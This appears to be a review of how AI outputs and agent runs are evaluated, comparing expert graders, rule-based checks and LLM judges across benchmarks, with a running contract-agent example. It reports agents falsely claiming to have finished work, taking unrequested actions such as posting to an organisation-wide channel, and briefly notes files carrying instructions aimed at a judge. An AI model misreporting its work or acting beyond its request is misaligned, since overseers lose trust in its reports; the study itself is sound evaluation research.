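The experts agreed more on the checklist because it left them less to interpret. One expert gave a model's answer to the grocery question an average rubric score of 4.2 and the other gave it 1.8, but the two experts credited it with 2 and 1.5 of the eight checklist items. Across all answers, the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.29 for the rubric and 0.52 for the checklist.

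Each expert's ranking agreed with their own rubric scores (tau = 0.77) more closely than the experts agreed with one another. Carelessness in filling in the forms is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between experts, although an expert who misread an answer would misjudge it in both the ranking and the rubric scores.

Despite the disagreement on single answers, the rubric, the checklist, the average rank and the solve rate all put the six models in the same order. The ten most lenient experts also produced that order, as did the ten strictest, although the strictest barely separated the top two models. In random subsets of the questions, 100 to 150 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next at a significance level of 0.01.

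An example with the contract agent shows how both results can hold. Suppose lawyers compare memos from two agents on the same batches of contracts, and each lawyer independently has a 60% chance of preferring the first agent's memo. Two lawyers will agree about a given batch only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If one lawyer compares the memos on each of 20 batches, the second agent will come out ahead 13% of the time and tie another 12%. With 413 batches, it will come out ahead less than 0.01% of the time, because the lawyers' disagreements average out and the first agent's small advantage becomes clear.

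Errors that all the graders share do not cancel out. If every lawyer favors longer memos and the second agent writes longer ones, extra batches only make the firm more confident in a mistaken ranking. A stable ranking also does little to help the firm decide whether to act on a particular memo, because two lawyers still disagree at that level.

ROUGE and BLEU matched the experts' grades poorly, both on single tasks and averaged over tasks. Arnal and colleagues calculated both metrics for 32 tasks, using an expert's answer as the reference text. On single tasks, the tau correlation with the experts' average rubric score was 0.29 for ROUGE and 0.21 for BLEU. Averaged over the tasks, ROUGE scored the top five models almost identically, between 0.41 and 0.43, and gave Mistral Large 0.36. BLEU ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, although the experts ranked it third. Much of the weak correlation on single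 tasks may come from the one model that both metrics separated from the rest.

### A judge that agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other

Arnal and colleagues also had an LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, fill in all three instruments for every task. Its tau with an individual expert was 0.47 to 0.51, depending on the instrument, higher than the 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. Its tau with the experts' average was 0.54 or 0.55.

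The researchers call this an artifact. They think the correlation is stronger because the judge's scores vary more than the experts'. But Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, so moving every score further from the middle doesn't change it. Wider spacing could affect tau only by producing fewer ties.

More likely, each expert's ranking reflects personal preferences and mistakes that the other expert doesn't share. Suppose 70% of lawyers would pass any given memo in a set and 30% would fail it. Two lawyers chosen at random will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the memos, while a judge that passes them all will agree with a randomly chosen lawyer on 70%. But if the majority has overlooked a contract that each memo should have mentioned, the judge is wrong about every memo. If both verdicts are defensible, the judge's verdict is only the more common one.

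The same reasoning applies to numerical scores. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at r because both reflect a common view, with independent errors on top. Each expert's correlation with the common view is then √r. If the judge's correlation with the common view is c and its errors are independent of the experts', then:

judge–expert correlation = c × √r, which is greater than r whenever c is greater than √r

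For the EuroExec rubric, the correlation between experts (r) was 0.29, so √r is 0.54. A judge whose correlation with the experts' common view (c) was 0.6 would correlate with an individual expert at 0.6 × 0.54, or 0.32. That is higher than the correlation between two experts, but the judge would account for only 36% of the variation in the common view. The less the experts agree, the easier it is for a judge to pass this comparison. The alternative annotator test has a similar limit because it also uses the other raters as its standard.

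The judge's average scores contain a separate error:

| Model | Rubric score from experts | Rubric score from judge | Checklist items met, experts | Checklist items met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
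| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts on both instruments. On the rubric, its average score across the six models also matched theirs (3.65), but its scores were more spread out, with 1.82 points between the best and worst models instead of 1.10. A firm that sets a pass mark could therefore accept different models depending on whose scores it uses. At 4.0, only Fable 5 would pass on the experts' scores, while GPT-5.5 would also pass on the judge's. At 3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pass on the experts' scores but fail on the judge's.

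Arnal and colleagues' claim that the judge overrates the best models and underrates the worst holds for the rubric but not for the checklist. On the checklist, the judge was stricter with every model, by about 1 point for Fable 5 and 11 points for Mistral Large. A correction for one instrument would therefore not work for the other.

The rubric error is regular enough to correct. Dividing each model's distance from 3.65 by 1.66 brings all the judge's averages to within about 0.11 of the experts'. However, that calculation uses the experts' scores for the same six models, and a seventh model might not follow the pattern. A firm that wants to use a pass mark would therefore need some expert ratings of the agent it is testing.

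The paper concludes that no automatic measurement matches human evaluation on such tasks. Its data support a narrower conclusion, that this judge was good enough to rank six models of quite different quality but not to decide which of them met a fixed standard. The researchers tested only one judge and did not test whether it could distinguish two versions of the same system, which would probably be harder.

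### Research proposals

LLM judges have done much worse at evaluating proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, all within two standard deviations of chance.

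Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair:

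| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement not overall but only where a researcher finished with strong confidence, and the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The 77% describes agreement on these clear cases. A firm that tested its judge only on memos a lawyer felt sure about would also find high agreement, but would not learn how the judge does on doubtful ones.

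The estimate of 77% is also uncertain. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no independent researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. They think this slightly underestimates agreement. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, and dropping the surplus pairs at random gave estimates between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels and another 27, so the test largely measures how well a model predicts two people's taste.

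The models' scores are uncertain too. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would get 55 or more pairs right (60%) about half the time. Fable 5's result may still be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time.

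Other models overtook Fable 5 when the prompt changed. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's scores, but when they were asked for their own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 56% to 62%. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it was shown the rubric and examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. Four proposals each appeared in ten of the 92 pairs, and without them the human estimate fell to 70%, while Fable 5 scored 62%. The results are good evidence that these models are unreliable judges of such proposals, but weak evidence about the size of the gap between models and humans or which model is best.

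Baig and colleagues found that the models made errors partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question, which the rubric told graders not to do. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. In earlier experiments, showing a judge the source document helped it find factual errors, but extra material can also lead it to focus on the wrong quality.

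The researchers' recorded discussions suggest that clearer writing, careful reading and better knowledge of the literature would have removed about a third of their disagreements. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one did not know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%, and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty accounted for another 21%. A language model classified the transcripts, so these percentages are approximate.

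*SoundnessBench* (2026) also tests models on research proposals. One judge, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, erred only by overrating them. Measured against expert labels, it recognised every high-soundness proposal but only 5.4% of the low-soundness ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.05. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the high-soundness proposals and 55.6% of the low-soundness ones, and J rose to 0.30.

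### One rubric or separate criteria

The checklist helped the EuroExec experts agree, but Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that LLM judges did worse when they scored each criterion separately. The researchers, at the policy research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing an automated grader on four sets of outputs that experts had graded: persuasive essays, long answers about biology, biology tasks for agents, and responses to attempts to get around a model's safety training.

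The grader scored each output individually, and the researchers measured how far its scores were from the expert's on average. This measure would detect stretched scores like those in EuroExec.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole rubric in one prompt | The largest and most consistent reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points below the baseline graders |
| A list of items to check | Possibly useful for small models or long lists, but no consistent advantage |
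| Criteria split up and scored separately | Consistently worse than simpler methods |
| A rubric refined by another model | Often added noise or fitted the synthetic test examples too closely |
| A prompt tuned by optimisation software (DSPy) | The same problems |

The baseline graders included GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, so part of the reduction may come from using stronger models. The comparison between methods is more useful to the manufacturer. Its lawyers could grade with a checklist while its LLM judge receives the whole rubric in one prompt. A trial on a few dozen memos would show whether RAND's result holds for contracts.

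In several cases, the single-rubric grader was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders to replace or supplement non-experts, but they advise checking these graders against domain experts first. The human comparison was a small pilot, and it gives the firm no reason to replace its lawyers, who are experts.

### Finished documents and code

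*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested work that is closer to an agent's output. The tasks came from 44 occupations and required finished products such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Experts compared each model's product with one made by a professional, without knowing which was which. On the 220 published tasks, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

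In EuroExec, by contrast, the judge agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.34 means that two experts agreed on 67% of pairs, and a tau of 0.47 means that the judge agreed with an expert on about 74%. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, graders and treatment of ties, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. A judge's success on written business advice is also weak evidence that it can check a spreadsheet. OpenAI did not consider its grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

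Even for code, where automated tests should be most reliable, passing them does not make the work acceptable to the people who maintain it. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR gave 18 tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to merge. Common faults included missing documentation, too few tests and poor code quality.

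METR followed this up in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), where project maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their code after a review, as a human programmer would. The tests check whether the code works, which is only part of what a maintainer wants, so the rejections don't necessarily mean the tests were wrong.

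*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's own index of general AI capabilities.

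## Tests of automated judges on agent runs

An agent's run is harder to judge than a one-page memo because it may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the result. Suppose the contract agent, at step 41 of 160, copies a notice period of 90 days as 30 days. Every later step is sensible and the memo reads well, but its deadline for giving notice is two months too late. To catch the mistake, a judge has to find that step and compare it with the contract. If the log records only that the agent opened the file, and not the file's contents, the judge can't catch it. The log also contains the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. For example, an agent can write that it has checked all 200 contracts after opening only 187.

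Researchers have tested judges on several thousand runs. Nearly all the tasks had a definite success condition, such as buying a particular product or changing a setting on a phone. The results therefore mainly show whether a judge detects what happened in a run and checks it thoroughly. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can distinguish a sound recommendation from a weak one, a question on which experts often disagree.

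### Rule-based checks that reject good work

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) was the first benchmark for LLM judges of web agents. Agents based on four models attempted 351 tasks, from online shopping to updating records in office software, in 1,302 runs. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning from each run and decided whether the agent had achieved its goal. On a subset that two people labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

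The tasks came from existing benchmarks, whose rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts accepted. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check requires the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that names the right park in a full sentence.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites, the three ways of grading gave these success rates:

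| Agent's model | Experts | LLM judge (GPT-4o) | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The checks underrated every agent and the judge overrated them all, but both wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by 8, so a correction that used one agent's error rates for both would fail here, as it did in Fiedler's biology test.

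In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers. Their paper, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the check rejected its work. In seven others, the task itself was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and some web tasks ran into a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA, a test designed to keep bots out.

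The 15.3% doesn't conflict with the 55.9% in AgentRewardBench, because the first is a share of recorded failures and the second is a share of real successes. For WebArena, both papers' results can be expressed as a share of recorded failures. The figures of Lù and colleagues imply that the experts would have accepted 24% of the runs that the checks failed, and Dong and colleagues found the same error in 5 of 23 such runs (22%). Both sets of runs come from the same collection, so the agreement is better evidence that the labels are reliable than that the finding applies to other runs.

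The audit's labels are also less certain than its interval suggests. Two LLM judges labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them without seeing the judges' answers. These 104 included every run on which the LLM judges disagreed. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104, with a kappa of 0.59. Depending on which of the four raters is right, between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts on these runs were wrong. The audit also left out runs that benchmarks had scored as successes, so it can't show how often the checks pass bad work.

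A check's accuracy depends on what it reads. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdict among 24 failures from WorkArena, where the checks compare records and fields in a database. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be about 12%. Another study found that checks that read the device's state matched human labels 94.6% of the time on a group of phone tasks. These results are a reason to run the contract agent's date checks on extracted fields rather than on the memo's exact wording.

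### Why judges pass failed runs

Lù and colleagues tested twelve LLM judges and measured their precision, the share of passed runs that had really succeeded. No judge had a precision above 70%, while the official checks reached 83.8%. The researchers concluded that LLM judges were not yet a reliable way to measure what agents can do.

But precision depends on the agents as well as the judge. When most runs fail, even a small rate of wrong passes adds up. On WebArena, where the experts accepted 38% of runs, the published figures imply that the GPT-4o judge had a sensitivity of about 0.89 and a specificity of about 0.76. If agents had succeeded on 80% of the tasks, a judge with the same error rates would have had a precision of:

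(0.89 × 0.80) / (0.89 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.20) = 0.94

Youden's J doesn't change with the success rate in this way. It was about 0.66 for the judge on WebArena and about 0.45 for the rule-based checks, which had a specificity of 0.91 but a sensitivity of only 0.54. By that measure the judge was better, despite its lower precision.

The reasons judges wrongly passed failed runs are more useful than how often they did so, because the models have since improved. Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it often accepted the agent's account of its own work. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had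 succeeded, and the judge accepted the statement.

The judge also missed parts of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after putting the right cereal in the basket, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. In another run, an agent found a travel time on a map but reported the task as impossible. The judge detected the time on the screen and passed the run, although the user never received an answer.

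Screenshots can help a judge detect a false account, but giving it more material doesn't always help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision was 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot, 61.5% when it saw the accessibility tree (a text description of the page's structure), and 62.1% when it saw both. In the audit of failed runs, by contrast, screenshots made a large difference. When Dong and colleagues removed them, each of their two LLM judges changed its verdict on 12 or 13 of the 150 runs. The number of wrongly rejected runs found fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

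Judges were much worse at spotting side effects, such as an agent ordering extra products on the way to the right one. When the GPT-4o mini judge reported a side effect in a run, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Whether a run had side effects is also less clear-cut than whether the agent reached its goal, because the rater has to decide which unnecessary actions could have unwanted consequences.

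### Judges that err in opposite directions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and phone apps in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their benchmark, Mobile-JudgeBench, has 931 trajectories from four agents on 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs as successes or failures, with two to four students on each run, and settled disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, two students agreed 88.4% of the time. The students' final labels marked 52.8% of the runs as successes, and two raters labelling at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

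The researchers combined six judging methods with five models. The 30 resulting judges matched the final labels between 76.4% and 90.9% of the time. The best judge's 90.9% isn't comparable with the students' 88.4%, which measures how often two students agreed with each other. If the students' errors were independent, each student would have to match the final label about 94% of the time for pairs to agree 88.4% of the time. On that assumption, the best judge matched the final labels slightly less often than an individual student did.

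Elaborate methods brought little benefit, and a simple prompt with the task, the actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run outperformed them. At about the same cost, 16 sharper screenshots worked slightly better than 48, and 192 very small ones worked clearly worse. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 91.2% with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192. When the judge had only three screenshots, also showing it the agent's reasoning raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. An agent's account of its work can be useful evidence, even though it misled the judge in the web tests.

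The most common type of error also depended on the model. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five borrowed methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, 30 of which were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, of which 71 were failures that the judges had accepted.

GPT-5-mini often relied too heavily on the last screenshot. If an agent switches on a setting and then returns to the home screen, that screenshot doesn't show the change. Qwen2.5-VL tended to accept partial work and ignore conditions in the instruction, such as when the user asked for the nearest car park and the agent chose another. Both models sometimes passed a run because the screen looked right, without checking the details.

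Such errors can distort a comparison of agents. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of an agent and a source benchmark by success rate, and the choice of judge moved some of them by up to 13 places. They then checked which measure of a judge best predicted whether its ranking would match the human one. The rank correlation with ranking quality was 0.90 for F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, 0.87 for balanced accuracy, and 0.00 for precision alone. A strict judge that passes only obvious successes can have high precision and still rank agents badly, because it rejects many good runs.

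Each of these labels is a single yes or no for the whole run. That suits a task such as setting an alarm, but it would leave out most of what a lawyer could say about a contract memo.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A verdict on the whole run doesn't tell the firm what to fix. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find individual errors and explain them. The tasks had definite outcomes. In customer support, the agent had to leave a shop's database in the correct state, and in data analysis, its tables and figures had to match a reference. The individual steps have no answer key, because it is partly a matter of judgement whether a tool call was unnecessary or an explanation to a customer was incomplete.

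Three LLM judges examined each step of 225 runs using only what the agent itself had seen up to that point. Whenever a judge reported an error, one of three data scientists read its critique along with the complete run. The data scientist then marked the critique as correct, as pointing to the right step for a poor reason, or as a false alarm. On 15 runs that all three rated, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78. The 1,131 critiques divide as follows:

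| Judge | Critiques | Right step, sound reason | Right step, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Even the better judges gave a poor reason for about a quarter of their reports. A firm that used the critiques to repair its agent would often look in the right place but try to fix the wrong fault. More reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B a much better judge, mainly by reducing false alarms.

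The data scientists rated only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the study can't show how many errors all three judges missed. The judges examined the same runs, however, so their results can be compared. Qwen3 had the lowest rate of false alarms, but it correctly located only 216 errors, while GPT-OSS-120B with high effort located 362. The raters also read each critique before rating it, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some of them. Having blind raters mark the errors themselves would be a stricter test but would take far more time.

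Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia collected labels for every step in *OSWORLD-PRO*. They divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after finishing the one before. Annotators recorded which subgoal each step of a run aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. Annotation took 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer independently labelled the same steps, then compared answers with the annotator.

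The table compares this second person with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate judge the researchers tested. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about a step | Second human rater | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it aim at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
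| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Over whole runs, the judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the second person. Judging feasibility and progress requires more interpretation than judging completion. A menu option may seem missing until somebody opens the right submenu, and a step that adds a needed function to a program but also introduces a bug could count as progress or not.

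The judge's lower scores on these two questions are more likely due to over-optimism than to the subjectivity that Wang and colleagues suspect. Subjectivity can explain only a small part of the gap, because two people agreed closely on both questions, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87, and the human score for feasibility was 30 points above the judge's. People called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, and the judge did so in 5.1%. Reasoning made this worse, since the same model without it called 9.7% infeasible and scored higher on the feasibility question.

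The same problem could arise with the contract agent. If the memo lists one supplier's payment history as unavailable, the judge has to determine whether the record is missing or the agent stopped searching too early. A judge that treats every task as feasible will mark the agent down for gaps in the firm's files.

The researchers then used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade 14 models as agents, including itself, and its grades placed it fifth. They took this as reassurance about self-preference, but the evidence is weak. The judge's success rate was 74.8%, and the four models above it scored between 75.7% and 77.7%. With 305 tasks, the margin of error on each figure is almost 5 points, so the result could easily hide a moderate bias in the judge's favour.

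### Damaged runs as test cases

Length bias and position bias can affect the judging of trajectories too. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, adds three weaknesses that arise only with agents:

- Trajectory-length bias is a preference for the run with more steps, even if the extra steps add nothing.
- Hallucination blindness is a failure to notice a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
- Argument blindness is a failure to notice that the agent gave a tool the wrong values.

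The proposed test needs no human ratings. The evaluator takes a run known to be correct, damages a copy, and asks the judge which of the two is better, once in each order. The software can make nine kinds of change, including altering a value passed to a tool, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, deleting a step, and cutting the run off halfway. To test for length bias, it repeats steps the agent has already taken, so that the worse run is also the longer one.

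KC has published no results for trajectories. Its only measurements come from having one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compare written answers, with ten original answers in each language. The model preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. We therefore don't know how common the three agent-specific biases are, although the judge made a similar error in the run where it accepted a search filter that the agent had never applied.

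The manufacturer could still use the method by taking 20 runs that its lawyers have approved, changing one notice period in each, and seeing how often the judge prefers the original. A judge that failed this test would be unfit to check dates. Passing would be weaker evidence, because an artificial error may be easier to spot than a real agent's mistakes. The method also works only where a change makes the run definitely worse. It wouldn't work for a change that made a run favour price over security of supply, because some lawyers would consider that an improvement.

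### Judges that look for evidence

The judges so far had to decide from the material they were given. An agentic judge can go and look for more. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe its work as a loop:

1. The judge chooses a check, *a*, according to its findings so far, *s*.
2. It carries out the check and observes the result, *o*.
3. It updates its findings: new *s* = u(*s*, *a*, *o*).
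4. It repeats these steps until it stops, then derives a verdict from the final findings: verdict = g(*s*).

Suppose the contract agent writes in a memo dated 15 April that the steel contract renews on 30 June, and advises giving notice now. The judge starts with the memo and the log. It opens the contract, which requires 90 days' notice, and records that the renewal date is correct but the deadline for notice was 1 April. Because that date has passed, it searches the supplier's folder for a later amendment that shortened the notice period. It finds none and fails the memo's advice, which a judge with only the memo would have had no reason to question.

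Some agentic judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result. Both kinds meet the definition only if the result of a check affects the verdict. Asking the same model five times and taking a vote would not qualify.

The idea became widely known through *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on software development. The paper introduced DevAI, a set of 55 tasks in which an agent has to build a small machine-learning program. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, such as loading a particular dataset or saving a chart under a given file name. Most requirements are clear-cut, so the main difficulty in judging them is finding the relevant file and checking it.

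Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted all the tasks. Three people then judged every requirement separately and discussed their differences to reach a consensus. Before the discussion, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, which is a lot for questions this concrete. For OpenHands, when the automated judges had only the files and no record of the run, the agentic judge matched the consensus on about 90% of requirements and an LLM judge without tools matched it on about 60%. With the record, the figures were about 92% and 71%. The agentic judge also needed far less time and money than the people.

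The researchers added the judge's abilities one at a time to see which ones mattered. Agreement was 65% when the judge could only ask a model about the requirement. It rose to 76% with a map of the project's files, to 82% when the judge could read them, and to 90% when it could locate the files a requirement referred to. Searching the agent's trajectory did not raise agreement further. Most of the gain came from finding and reading the evidence. The survey by You and colleagues notes that giving this judge a memory of earlier findings brought little benefit and may have spread errors from one verdict to the next.

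DevAI suits agentic judges because they can open the files that contain the decisive evidence. In a comparison by You and colleagues, five agentic judges showed less consistent gains over three reasoning models that use no tools. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers to a hard question, the best agentic judge, TIR-Judge, scored 66.7%, and the best model without tools scored 67.7%. The other four agentic judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best model without tools scored 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges again scored lower than that model.

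These tests use fixed pairs of text answers, so a judge can run code or search for facts but usually has nothing to open or inspect. The judges also use different small models with different training, which may explain part of the differences in their results. The comparison shows that extra checks don't improve every judgement, but it isn't evidence about agent runs.

More checks also create more chances for error. A judge may investigate the wrong claim, rely on a weak source or misread a result, and then give a wrong verdict that looks well supported. A file it opens might also contain instructions aimed at the judge.

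### Accuracy on successful and failed runs

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, compared judges with and without tools on long computer tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one without using AI. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that a recording that fulfilled its original instruction failed the new one. For example, one instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing, colouring and successfully exporting a pentagon.

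The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median of 121 steps. The success condition is definite but can depend on a single detail. When a judge based on Qwen 3.6 27B was given the recordings without any instruction, it passed 98.9% of both the successes and the failures.

The researchers tested the judges on a harder subset of 528 items, chosen because three other models often got them wrong. They tested eight models both with and without tools, and the figures below cover five of them. Without tools, the model received the screenshots and actions in one request. With tools, it worked as a coding agent that could choose which screenshots to open.

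| Model | Successes accepted, without tools → with tools | Failures rejected, without tools → with tools | Balanced accuracy, without tools → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% | 68.6% → 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% | 77.4% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% → 67.4% | 47.2% → 71.1% | 66.5% → 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% | 77.6% → 70.4% |
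| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% | 60.1% → 46.8% |

Four of the eight models did better with tools and four did worse. Only GPT-5.5 improved greatly. Tools mainly made several others, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen 3.6 27B, stricter judges: they caught more failures but also rejected more good work. The test can't establish why, because the set-ups also differed in how they presented the images and managed long records.

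Balanced accuracy hides these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and Qwen 3.6 27B without them have almost the same balanced accuracy, 77.7% and 77.6%. Suppose both graded an agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks, with the error rates in the table:

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.656 × 0.60 + 0.103 × 0.40 = 0.43

Qwen 3.6 27B: 0.938 × 0.60 + 0.385 × 0.40 = 0.72

The measured success rate would be 43% with one judge and 72% with the other. A firm that chose its judge by balanced accuracy would not see this difference.

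Unrequested actions were especially hard for the judges to recognise. In one item, the person in the recording completed a project-management task and then posted an unrequested update to an organisation-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. A judge that checks only for the requested result will miss this kind of failure. The contract agent would fail in the same way if it wrote a good memo but also emailed it to the supplier without being asked.

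Swapping instructions produces near misses, but real agents also crash, repeat themselves or drift from the task. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the most common real failure was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A simple program might flag many such runs without an LLM judge, though it would have to allow for pages that load slowly. The recordings also contain no written reasoning from agents, so they can't show whether an agent's false account of its work would mislead these newer judges as it misled GPT-4o.

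Even with definite instructions, reviewers could not always tell whether a recording showed a success. Annotators made 850 recordings intended as successes, but the researchers dropped 327 as examples of success because reviewers could not resolve their doubts about them. The judges' accuracy on doubtful cases is therefore unknown, as it is in *TASTE*, which used clear-cut pairs. The researchers also didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

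## Reports from working systems and deployed agents

Researchers who study judges can label a thousand runs, but people who build an agent for a particular job usually check their judge on a hundred outputs or fewer, or just compare its average score with that of a few experts. The manufacturer would be in the same position as these builders, so their reports are a good guide to what it could learn from a small check and how it could misread the result.

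### A drug-repurposing agent

*Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex* (Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps doctors and biologists look for new uses for existing drugs. The user types a question in ordinary language, and a planning agent passes it to specialised agents, which run established programs on a database of genes, diseases and drugs. DIAMOnD finds genes closely connected to those already linked to a disease, while TrustRank and Closeness Centrality rank candidate drugs. DIGEST tests whether a set of genes has more functions in common than random sets do, and an LLM explains the result in prose.

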